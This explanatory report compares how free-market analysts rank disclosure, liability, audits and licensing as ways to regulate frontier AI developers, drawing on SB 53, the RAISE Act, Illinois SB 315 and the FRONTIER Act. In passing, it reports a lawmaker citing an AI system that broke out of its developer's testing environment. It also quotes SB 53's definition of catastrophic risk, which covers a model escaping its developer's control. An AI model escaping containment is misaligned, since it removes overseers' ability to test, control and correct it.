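# Disclosure, liability, standards and licensing: how free-market analysts rank ways to regulate frontier AI

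## The instruments, the people who rank them and the laws in dispute

Frontier AI regulation covers laws and proposed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. American lawmakers usually define these companies by the computing power they have used. The state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the heavier duties start at a revenue threshold. Legislators have argued since 2024 over what these companies should have to do about the risk that a model contributes to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

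Free-market analysts start with a presumption against regulation and ask its proponents to prove the need. They often judge a proposed rule by how much it limits what a firm may do, and prefer the least restrictive rule that addresses a proven harm. Many rank mandatory disclosure as the least restrictive option and licensing as the most, but disagree about where liability and standards fall. Safety advocates, who seek public rules to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, object that under a disclosure rule a company can fully describe a model's dangers and still release it.

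### One release, five possible rules

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts the case. It raises the question of what lawmakers may demand of a company that is about to release a model that might help attackers break into computer systems.

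A disclosure mandate, usually ranked as the mildest instrument, is a legal duty to publish information or report it to government, with no duty to change the product. The company would publish its safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, along with a report on the new model and its risk assessment. If that assessment shows that the model writes working attack code, the company must say so but can still release the model the same day. It must also report serious incidents to a government office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Any pressure to behave better comes from the people who read the documents. Legislators can also require the company to comply with the framework it has published, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, would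 do.

Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it happens. Suppose a gang uses a company's AI model to lock a hospital out of its records, and the hospital sues the company. Under negligence, the hospital has to prove fault, for instance by showing that the company skipped a test a reasonably careful developer would have run. Under strict liability, the company pays without proof of fault, provided the hospital can trace the harm to the model. Either rule can prevent harm only through the threat of having to pay. A firm facing a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment has reason to spend up to $10 million to remove that risk, but a firm with only $50 million to lose has reason to spend only up to $500,000. Legislators can also soften liability with a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some claims if it has met stated conditions.

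A standard is a requirement on the product or on how it is made. A performance standard sets the result and leaves the method open. For example, it might require the model to refuse 99 of every 100 requests for working attack code in a fixed test. A design standard sets the method, so it might require the company to run a particular kind of filter on users' requests even if the company has invented a better safeguard. The company can release the model without permission, but it breaks the law if the model falls short, whether or not anyone is harmed. Someone also has to write the test, which is difficult for a model like this one because a thief and a security engineer may type the same request.

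An outside audit requires a company to open its records to an independent examiner, who reports on what they contain. A bad report does not by itself stop a release. Audits differ in what the examiner must determine. Illinois SB 315, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says is the first state AI law to require independent auditors, has them check whether the company complies with its obligations, so a company with an undemanding framework could do well. The FRONTIER Act would add a harder check for the very largest developers, on whether their precautions are adequate to the risk. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that government approves to check a developer's safety practices, would carry it out. The bill calls these organisations "licensed", which can mislead because developers themselves do not need a licence.

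A licensing rule, also called prior approval, forbids an activity until an official approves it. The company submits its evidence, and it cannot release the model if the official refuses or never answers. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. None of the three states that have since passed frontier AI laws adopted it. A government power to block releases is similar, but it puts the burden on officials. The company may release its model unless they act, so delay works in its favour.

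Most bills combine instruments. The FRONTIER Act contains published frameworks, minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write for those frameworks, and yearly audits. Analysts can therefore rank the instruments in the same order and still disagree about how restrictive a bill is.

### Who does the ranking, and what they have at stake

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. In September 2025, seven months before Mythos, Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, urged a House subcommittee to pass a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state rules on frontier models. States would still police harmful uses of AI after the fact, through laws that apply to everyone. Thierer allowed that Congress might consider "light-touch" federal rules for AI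 safety, such as transparency requirements and tailored liability rules, so he treats both disclosure and some forms of liability as acceptable. He was less favourable to audits, and wanted Congress to preempt state laws that use them to look for algorithmic bias.

Several other institutes argue from similar premises. The Cato Institute and the Reason Foundation are libertarian, the American Enterprise Institute leans conservative, and the Abundance Institute is a younger group that promotes emerging technologies. Neither they nor R Street train frontier models, so none of them would have to comply with the rules they criticise. They argue mainly from conviction, since they were sceptical of regulation long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier AI.

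Dean Ball's affiliations are more complicated. At the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he was the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. He then became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, and in mid-2026 announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that he would keep an independent public voice and that the team would be separate from the company's lobbying operation. But his employer is now a frontier developer that competes directly with Anthropic, and in the same interview he accused Anthropic of presenting an anticompetitive move as a safety measure. His earlier writing on AI rules predates his move to OpenAI.

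Ball and Thierer also disagree about the states. Ball regards them as laboratories and spoke well of the converging transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois. He was more alarmed by the prospect of federal officials testing models in secret. Thierer had told Congress that the laboratory idea fails when one or two large states in effect legislate for the whole country. The evidence favours him on that point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that the three state laws already amount to a de facto national standard, because developers release their models everywhere. Thierer also complained of a confusing patchwork of laws, but the firm finds the three laws "substantially harmonized", which weakens that complaint, at least for frontier models so far.

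On the safety side, Americans for Responsible Innovation is a group that advocates for AI rules. Its statement on the federal bill is titled *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The Institute for Law and AI is a nonprofit that researches the legal questions AI raises.

Dario Amodei is an unusual safety advocate because he runs Anthropic, one of the companies that the rules would bind. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained why Anthropic had first supported disclosure laws, including all three state statutes. He thought that while the risks were still hard to specify, legislators were likely to write pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. Like a free-market analyst, he cited the argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs.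 After Mythos, he judged that the evidence had changed and called for compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models, based on the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft safety. He and Thierer partly agree on preemption, though Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary of its proposals, favors "surgical" preemption that leaves states free to legislate on matters such as child safety.

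A company that proposes rules for its own industry invites suspicion. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to list its shares. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's later proposals "regulatory capture", by which he meant rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb but start-ups cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report the exchange in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

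Outsiders can't settle Amodei's motives, but they can check the cost argument against the legislation. The Illinois statute targets developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The FRONTIER Act would exempt from its framework and audit duties any developer that has spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years. Few start-ups come near either figure. However, the exemptions leave a gap, since safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those anyone can download and alter.

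### Laws and proposals from 2024 to 2026

CSIS covers the events below as far as June 2026.

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, whose duties included a "kill switch" for dangerous models.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter disclosure law from the same state senator, Scott Wiener.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53.
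- April 2026: Anthropic releases Mythos to a restricted set of users.
- June 2026: The White House issues an executive order inviting developers to give government early access to their models.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315, with its compulsory audits.
- 23 July 2026: Three Republicans and three Democrats introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei publishes an outline for federal legislation.

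The Illinois law has been enacted but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine says its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, so evidence on how a compulsory state audit of a frontier developer works in practice will not be available for some time.

The federal bill has moved less. Its sponsors presented it as urgent. In the press release, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action by early September. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September,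 according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the end of September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, and as of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen write, no new law had followed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) came out in that lull. It rejects a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, and proposes five principles for legislation. According to VandeHei and Allen's summary, these would require risk assessments and audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. The government could also block training or release. Most of these measures are well above disclosure on the free-market scale. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine National Review, described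 the essay's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. But the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits of their own on the same day.

CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals have failed, while the ones that passed stay close to what the industry already does. Legislators have wavered most on outside evaluation. The first version of the RAISE Act and a July 2025 version of SB 53 both included it, but the legislatures dropped it before the governors signed. Illinois then kept it. Some free-market analysts fear a ratchet, in which each rule makes a stricter one more likely and a return to the earlier position less likely. They can fairly cite Illinois, which went beyond disclosure within a year of California's law. The two deletions are evidence against a ratchet, because in both cases legislators were considering the stricter rule and opposition was enough to remove it.

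## What makes one intervention more restrictive than another

Free-market writers were ranking kinds of regulation decades before frontier AI existed. They mostly argued about who may cut hair, trim trees or design interiors, and they wanted states to protect customers without shutting people out of a trade. Their work already contains the presumption against regulation and the "least restrictive" rule that analysts now apply to AI, but not the ranking that starts with mandatory disclosure.

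### Rankings from before AI

The simplest scale comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who separated three levels of control over an occupation in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Under registration, people must put their names on an official list, and officials can't turn away anyone who is willing to sign. Under certification, the government vouches for people who have passed a test and reserves a title for them, but others may still do the work. In most states, for example, anyone could practise accountancy, but only those who had passed could put "CPA" after their names. Under licensing, a person who works without approval faces a fine or jail. Friedman could see a case for registering taxi drivers, so that a passenger robbed at night could identify the driver by the number in the cab, but he opposed licensing even for doctors.

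The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that challenges licensing laws, linked its licensing work to Friedman's book in *Thinkers of Freedom and IJ* (2006). Its legislative counsel, Lee McGrath, devised a longer scale to show to state legislators, with eight options ranging from market competition to licensing. According to Hemphill and Carpenter (2016), in *Occupations*, McGrath had noticed that legislators feel compelled to act and tend to choose a licence when the only alternative is nothing. The scale was meant to give them milder options to vote for. Hemphill and Carpenter added several private options near the mild end, such as rating sites and voluntary bonding.

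A year later Ross (2017), in *The Inverted Pyramid*, drew the scale for the Institute as an upside-down pyramid. It has eleven levels, from least to most restrictive:

1. Market competition. Bad providers lose customers, and online reviews speed this up. After Washington, D.C., abolished its licence for tour guides, an analysis of nearly 15,000 reviews found no significant change in quality.
2. Self-disclosure. A business volunteers evidence about its past work, such as references or a link to its reviews.
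3. Private certification. A non-government body vouches for people who meet its requirements. About 36% of American car mechanics hold one well-known certificate, though few states require mechanics to have a licence.
4. Voluntary bonding or insurance. The business pays an outside company to cover customers' losses, which gives that company a reason to check the business first.
5. Private lawsuits. An injured customer sues.
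6. Deceptive trade practice laws. Customers can sue over deceptive or unfair conduct, and the state attorney general can investigate and seek penalties.
7. Inspections. Officials check the premises or the finished work, as they do with restaurants.
8. Mandatory bonding or insurance. Denver makes tree trimmers carry liability cover, since a falling branch can wreck a neighbour's roof.
9. Registration. Providers must give officials their name, address and a description of their services before they start.
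10. State certification. California, for instance, reserves the title "Certified Interior Designer" for people who meet its criteria, but lets anyone design interiors.
11. Licensing. Nobody may do the work without the state's approval.

Government involvement begins at the fifth level. Under Ross's rule for choosing among the levels, lawmakers should first demand "systematic, empirical evidence of harm" and then pick the least restrictive option that gives the protection needed. People who quote the rule from memory can easily leave out the requirement that the option give enough protection, which rules out mild options that don't work.

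The Institute turned the rule into a procedure in a model bill for state legislatures, the *Occupational Licensing Review Act* (2018). Legislative staff presume that competition and private remedies protect consumers well enough, and anyone who wants a new rule must provide evidence of "present, significant, and substantiated harms". If they do, staff recommend a tool that suits the harm. They may suggest disclosure if sellers mislead buyers, inspections if premises are dirty, and compulsory insurance if the danger falls on people who have no contract with the provider. Frontier AI's worst risks fall on such people. For example, a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may not be a customer of the developer. By analogy, the Institute's approach would lead to compulsory insurance, which is much more restrictive than disclosure on its scale.

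Stephen Breyer, then a Harvard law professor and later a Supreme Court justice, reached a similar rule without the libertarian premises. In his 1979 article on regulatory failure and "less restrictive alternatives" (in Spanish, *Analizando el fracaso en la regulación*), he treated the unregulated market as the norm and asked proponents of intervention to show that it achieves an important public goal the market can't. He defended this as a working method that people of very different politics could accept. He was most concerned about mismatches, in which regulators apply the wrong tool to a market failure. A disclosure rule may be the right response when buyers lack information, but if the price of steel leaves out the damage from a mill's smoke, telling steel buyers about the smoke may do little for the people who live next to the mill. Breyer also complained that officials rarely explored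 alternatives such as taxes, which don't appear on the Institute's lists.

Adam Thierer's scale is about technologies, so it is closer to the AI debate. *Technopanics* (Thierer, 2013) describes four responses to a risky invention. Prohibition bans it. Anticipatory regulation controls how people use it without banning it, for example through licensing. Resiliency prepares people for the risk through education, "transparency and labeling" and tools they can use themselves. Adaptation leaves people to learn by trial and error. Thierer observed that society has adapted to hammers, although people have occasionally killed with them, and that it bans most private ownership of uranium.

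In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), Thierer reduced the choice to the "permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before releasing something new. He answered no by default and put the burden of proof on anyone who says yes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the approach for AI as one in which government would only enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through voluntary measures. But Thierer wrote that precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

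An AI-assisted attack that killed dozens of people would be tangible and irreversible, and most people would call it catastrophic. Analysts disagree about how likely such an attack is and how soon it might happen. Thierer's exception at least lets them argue about a disaster that hasn't occurred yet, while the Institute's demand for "present" harm does not. That demand suits tree trimming, where accidents are common and a legislator can compare states that license the trade with states that don't. When a harm is rare and very large, the first solid evidence may be the disaster itself, and until then anyone who follows the Institute's procedure will keep recommending no new rule.

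### Where disclosure sits on these scales

Thierer's 2013 scale doesn't settle how restrictive a disclosure mandate is. He put transparency under resiliency, one step from the mildest response and well short of licensing, which seems to support the usual AI ranking. But he described resiliency as something that grows from the bottom up, which public policy may encourage but officials can't force on people or institutions. A law that compels a company to publish its safety framework imposes transparency from above, so it doesn't match that description. It doesn't fit naturally under anticipatory regulation either, because Thierer defined that category by control over how people use a technology, and a disclosure mandate leaves every use open. His later testimony to Congress does show that he regards transparency requirements as light-touch.

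Ross's second level is easy to misread in the same way. "Self-disclosure" there is voluntary, as when a lawn service prints its review score on a flyer because customers like to see one. If the owner stops printing it, nobody can fine the business. A disclosure mandate carries penalties and applies to firms that would rather stay silent, so it belongs among the government measures, and Ross's pyramid has no level for it. The Institute's longer model bill includes mandatory disclosure as the seventh of sixteen steps, after private lawsuits (fifth) and deceptive trade practice laws (sixth). The Institute kept disclosure seventh, after lawsuits, in its *Occupational Regulation Defense Act* (2021). The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, uses the same order in its *Occupational Licensing Defense Act*. A checklist from the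 State of Oklahoma has thirteen steps and leaves out mandatory disclosure.

| Scale | Private lawsuits | Mandatory disclosure | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemphill and Carpenter | Level with market competition | Absent | Last |
| Ross | 5th of 11 | Absent | 11th |
| Institute for Justice, 2018 | 5th of 16 | 7th | 16th |
| Oklahoma | 4th of 13 | Absent | 13th |
| Thierer, 2013 | Absent | Unclear | Anticipatory regulation |

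These writers generally treated a private lawsuit as the least restrictive option government can offer. Hemphill and Carpenter even classed private litigation as "private governance", although a public court hears the case. An analyst who ranks disclosure as less restrictive than liability for AI departs from the older free-market order and needs to explain why. The usual reason is that nobody can predict a verdict after a catastrophe. This argument has some force because the scale is so different. Ross illustrated lawsuits with a Virginia customer who won just over $1 million for an infection caught during a pedicure, whereas the frontier AI laws concern events that cause a billion dollars of damage.

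An older free-market argument for treating disclosure as mild is that information requirements leave consumers free to choose, while traditional regulation removes some of their choices. *Can Regulators Reform?*, a book review in the libertarian magazine Reason, reported this argument, along with a warning that such requirements can burden both producers and consumers.

ALEC has also used disclosure to exempt workers from licensing. Under *The Occupational Licensing Consumer Choice Act* (2019), another of its model bills, the authorities must drop a case against a worker charged with practising without a licence if the worker can produce a signed statement telling the customer that they were unlicensed. Disclosure replaces a heavier rule in that bill, but frontier AI had no licensing rule to replace, so a disclosure law adds a duty. Whether a free-market analyst should welcome a disclosure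 law therefore depends partly on what legislators would otherwise have done.

### Six things that "restrictive" can mean

The lists above mix several quantities, although numbering the steps suggests that each has more of a single quantity than the one before. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law and AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss seven factors in the design of AI rules, including whether a rule prevents harm or responds to it, how it affects the concentration of power and how easily officials can enforce it. They warn that these factors often conflict, and they offer no ranking of interventions. Restrictiveness in particular depends mainly on six dimensions.

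Thierer cares most about whether people need permission to act, but the Institute's order doesn't follow that criterion. The 2018 model bill ranks registration as milder than certification, even though its definitions forbid an unregistered person to work for pay and allow an uncertified person to do so. Inspections rank as milder than both, but Ross notes that builders need a permit to start and an inspector's approval to finish. Even compulsory bonding can give a private company a veto. If a customer collects on a California auctioneer's bond, the auctioneer can't go back to work until a surety company agrees to issue another.

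Timing matters because a rule that applies before any harm occurs binds careful and careless firms alike. A lawsuit affects only the firms accused of causing harm, though the prospect of being sued may worry the rest. By this measure a disclosure mandate is more restrictive than liability, which helps explain why the Institute put lawsuits first.

Official discretion is the freedom someone in authority has to decide the outcome. Friedman's registration clerk has none. Friedman thought once a few people decide who may enter an occupation, irrelevant considerations are likely to affect their decisions, and he quoted a 1952 Texas statute that required applicants for a pharmacist's licence to swear that they were not communists. Liability also involves discretion, since a judge or jury decides afterwards what reasonable care would have been. A disclosure law gives officials little discretion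 if it lists what the company must publish, and much more if an official can reject the document as inadequate.

Compliance cost is the money and staff time a firm spends obeying a rule. David Sacks's complaint about start-ups and fixed costs concerns compliance cost.

Effect on entry is how much an intervention keeps newcomers out of a market. Three Republican senators, Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Ben Sasse, gave it most of the weight in the *Restoring Board Immunity Act of 2017*, a bill on occupational licensing. They listed ten options, from market competition through lawsuits and inspections to government certification, and called them "equally restrictive". They ranked only two kinds of licence as more restrictive. Most levels of the pyramid are therefore equal when restriction means restriction on entry.

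The last dimension is ease of repeal. Ross calls licensing "a one-way ratchet" in an endnote, because legislatures almost never repeal a licence without a court order. Friedman's explanation was that barbers care much more about the rules for barbers than their customers do. There are exceptions, and the Institute's *Alternatives to Licensing* reports that Michigan dropped its licence for house painters in 2019 after it emerged that most consumers and even painters didn't know about it.

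Applied to a frontier developer, and assuming a typical version of each instrument, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | Disclosure mandate | Negligence liability | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None needed | None needed | Needed for each release |
| Timing | Before harm | After harm | Before harm |
| Discretion | Low, if the law lists the contents | High, in court | High, in an agency |
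| Compliance cost | Modest and regular | Precautions, and rarely a huge payment | Application and delay |
| Entry | Small fixed cost | Little obstacle | Newcomers must wait for approval |
| Repeal | Few people gain from keeping it | Legislators can cap or bar claims | Licence holders may defend it |

### Why the dimensions give only a partial order

An analyst can score each rule on every dimension, with higher scores for more restriction. One rule is clearly less restrictive than another if it scores lower on at least one dimension and no higher on the rest. Disclosure scores the same as licensing on timing and lower on the other five dimensions, so an analyst can rank it as less restrictive without deciding which dimensions matter most.

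Neither disclosure nor liability is more restrictive than the other on every measure. Disclosure takes effect earlier, but liability leaves more to a court's discretion. The ranking is therefore a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others can't. An analyst who wants to rank every intervention from mildest to harshest has to decide how much weight to give each measure.

Which intervention ranks as more restrictive can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose disclosure scores 2 on timing and 1 on discretion, while liability scores 1 on timing and 2 on discretion. If timing counts double, disclosure is more restrictive, with a total of 5 to liability's 4. If discretion counts double, liability is more restrictive by the same margin. Someone who wants the law to leave firms alone until they hurt somebody will give timing more weight, while discretion will matter more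 to someone who wants firms to know in advance what the law will cost them. Evidence about AI could not show either choice to be mistaken, because the two people want different things from the law.

Some interventions can be ranked without weighing different burdens against each other, because one includes everything the other requires. A licence that requires everything a disclosure law does, and also makes the company wait for approval, is at least as restrictive as that law. Adding an audit to a disclosure law likewise can't make it less restrictive. Liability and disclosure mandates can't be ranked this way because neither includes the other, which is why liability's position varies between analysts' lists.

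The details of a rule can reverse even the clear rankings. If a licensing official had to approve any complete one-page form within two days, most developers would prefer that system to a disclosure law that required a thousand pages every month.

### An invented example with two firms

The figures in this example are invented. A large developer releases one new model each year and earns $5 million a day from it, or about $1.8 billion a year.

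Suppose a frontier AI developer loses $5 million for each day a release is delayed. A disclosure law costs the developer $1 million a year in staff and legal fees. Under a liability rule, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of having to pay $10 billion, so its expected cost is also $1 million a year. A licensing rule that makes it wait 60 days before a release costs it $300 million.

On average, disclosure and liability cost the same, and licensing costs 300 times as much as either. Some of the $300 million might be delayed rather than lost, because customers who can't buy the model in March may buy it in May. If half of it were, the delay would still cost 150 times as much as disclosure. Disclosure and liability are equal only on average, because disclosure costs the same every year, while liability costs nothing in almost every year but could bankrupt the company in a bad one. A cautious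 board might well pay more than $1 million a year to be rid of that risk, and an insurer would charge more than $1 million a year to take it on.

This example applies the same three rules to a hypothetical firm with $5 million in yearly revenue, or about $13,700 a day, and $10 million in assets.

| | Large developer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $1.8 billion | $5 million |
| Disclosure | $1 million | $1 million |
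| Liability, expected cost | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 60-day licensing delay | $300 million | $820,000 |

Disclosure is the most expensive of the three for the small firm, taking 20% of its revenue, compared with about 0.05% for the large developer. The delay costs less because the firm has less revenue to lose. Liability hardly restricts the firm, because it has only $10 million to lose, which makes its expected cost $1,000 (0.0001 × $10 million). But liability also does little to protect the public. If the $10 billion accident happened, the victims would go without at least $9.99 billion of what the court had awarded them.

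The reversal between disclosure and licensing could easily disappear, because the licensing estimate includes only the 60-day wait, and a real application would also need documents. If the firm had to prepare the same papers as under the disclosure law, licensing would cost $1.82 million and return to the top of the ranking. A small firm with no other income might also run out of cash during the wait, which a figure for lost revenue doesn't capture.

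Which rule is more restrictive also depends on the company's size. A 60-day delay costs 60/365 of a year's revenue, so it equals the $1 million cost of disclosure when revenue is about $6.1 million. Above that point, the delay is more expensive. A company at Illinois's $500 million threshold would lose about $82 million to the delay, and disclosure would have to cost more than that to be the more expensive rule. On these numbers, disclosure costs more than the delay only for small firms, which is a reason to exempt them from disclosure rules, as the Illinois threshold already does.

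## Why disclosure is placed at the bottom

Free-market analysts who rank disclosure as the mildest rule for frontier AI rely on some version of five premises: the company keeps control of its product decisions; complying costs little, and the cost doesn't grow with the company; officials need little technical knowledge to enforce the rule; the information helps people make better decisions later; and legislators can easily repeal the rule if it proves a mistake. California's SB 53, the first state frontier AI law, is the obvious test case. The first two premises hold up best, at least for large companies.

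### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies as soon as a company starts training, and it counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Brookings also wrote that no model had yet crossed the computing threshold, but *SB 53 FAQs*, which describes an earlier version of the bill, had already said that OpenAI and xAI had crossed it.

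Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Because of that last condition, an attack on hospitals might fall outside the definition if a gang steered the model by hand, but would be covered if the model ran the attack by itself.

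| | Every frontier developer | Large developers also |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at each release | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to get in touch | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Publish and review yearly | Nothing | A safety framework |
| Report privately to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models |
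| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | An anonymous internal channel |
| Fines | None in the penalty clause | Up to $1 million per violation |

The safety framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers in a model) from theft. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the original for five years.

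The private reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Journalists can't obtain any of these reports under the state's public records law.

Whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. If a dismissed employee shows that speaking up contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Only the attorney general can seek the fines, which apply to missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

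### The company keeps its product decisions

The treatment of shutdown switches shows how disclosure differs from a product requirement. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a shutdown switch. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required developers only to describe whether they could shut a model down, which an analysis for the California State Assembly called "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted law's list of disclosure topics doesn't mention shutdown. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53 for this kind of restraint, arguing that the legislature had left companies room to experiment by avoiding rigid technical requirements and approvals before release.

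However, SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework as well as publish it. For example, a company's framework might promise to hold back any model that helps novices make a pathogen until an outside laboratory has tested the safeguards. If the company then releases such a model without that test, it breaks the law, even if it publicly announces the change. SB 53 therefore contains a product standard that each company writes for itself.

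Defenders of the premise can answer that the company was free to promise less and can amend its framework if it publishes its reasons. That answer works, but the freedom to promise less gives companies an incentive to be vague, because detailed promises carry more legal risk than a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is also small for the largest companies. A developer earning $5 million a day makes that much in under five hours.

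### Small, fixed costs

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute estimated in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with New York's RAISE Act in the first year, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At the time, the bill still included outside audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, so complying with a pure disclosure law would probably take fewer hours.

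Even so, they are low for a company of this size. California's economists used an average wage of $56.40 an hour for similar compliance work. At that wage, the first year would cost $60,000 to $158,000. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, it would cost $158,000 to $416,000. The top figure is about 0.08% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold.

The method is less reassuring than the numbers, because Rinehart asked language models to read the bill and estimate the hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes how he had tested the idea a few months earlier. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies facing rules that had official estimates. The rule most like SB 53 was a proposed federal one that would have made developers of advanced models report every quarter to the Commerce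 Department. Officials expected it to take each company 333 hours a year. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. The results for this rule give him little support, since one chatbot's estimate was below the official figure and another's was close to it. Nobody compared any of the estimates with the hours a real company had worked, and Rinehart admitted that the chatbot estimates were "heroic" and offered them as a gut check. Trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce told the department that its own figure was much too low, and in 2018 federal auditors found one agency estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. But the premise would still hold if Rinehart's highest estimate were too low by a factor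 of ten, because the cost would be under 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

Critics have a better objection, that counting hours of paperwork misses the main risk. A detailed report could show rivals how a company works and show attackers where it is weak. Companies may black out secrets, which partly answers the objection, but every deletion makes the report less useful to the public. Smaller firms also have reason to worry about the paperwork itself. In his testimony to Congress, Thierer quoted the line "paperwork favors the powerful", meaning that only people with resources get through it. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it requires little more from smaller frontier developers than they would put on a product page, but other legislators may be less careful. The Reason Foundation pointed out that New York's bill, before Hochul signed it, covered some models that cost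 as little as $5 million to build.

### What officials need to know, and what they learn

A lawyer in the attorney general's office doesn't need to know how to train a model to check whether a company has posted a framework. This matters to analysts who doubt that government can keep up with the technology. The Reason Foundation noted that the field still has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour, so officials who had to decide what is safe would have little to base their decisions on.

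Enforcing the rest of SB 53 takes more knowledge. Suppose a developer tests its model on twenty easy questions and reports that it gives no meaningful help to someone making a virus. The summary might be accurate but misleading, and an official could tell only by knowing that the questions were easy. Whistleblowers can supply some of that expertise. Enforcement is also easier than writing a standard, because officials have to understand what one company promised and did, not decide what every company should do. Disclosure therefore needs less expertise than the rules ranked above it, but if officials have none, the ban on misleading statements is close to useless.

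Legislators also need technical advice to keep the law aimed at the right companies. According to the Reason Foundation, the computing power needed for a given level of ability often halves every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed the law would take half as many by January 2027 and a quarter by May 2028, and the developer of the newer model would have no obligations under the law. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns against definitions that are too narrow as well as those so broad that they burden relatively harmless models.

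One argument for disclosure is that it lets legislators learn what is going wrong before they choose a stricter rule. SB 53's preamble gives this reason, and Brookings describes the law as a way to build an evidence base without freezing the technology. Some libertarians object to secrecy for similar reasons. When reports suggested that the White House would not publish its framework for voluntary model testing, the Cato Institute's press release *Cato's Londoño* (2026) said that an unpublished framework "won't reassure anyone".

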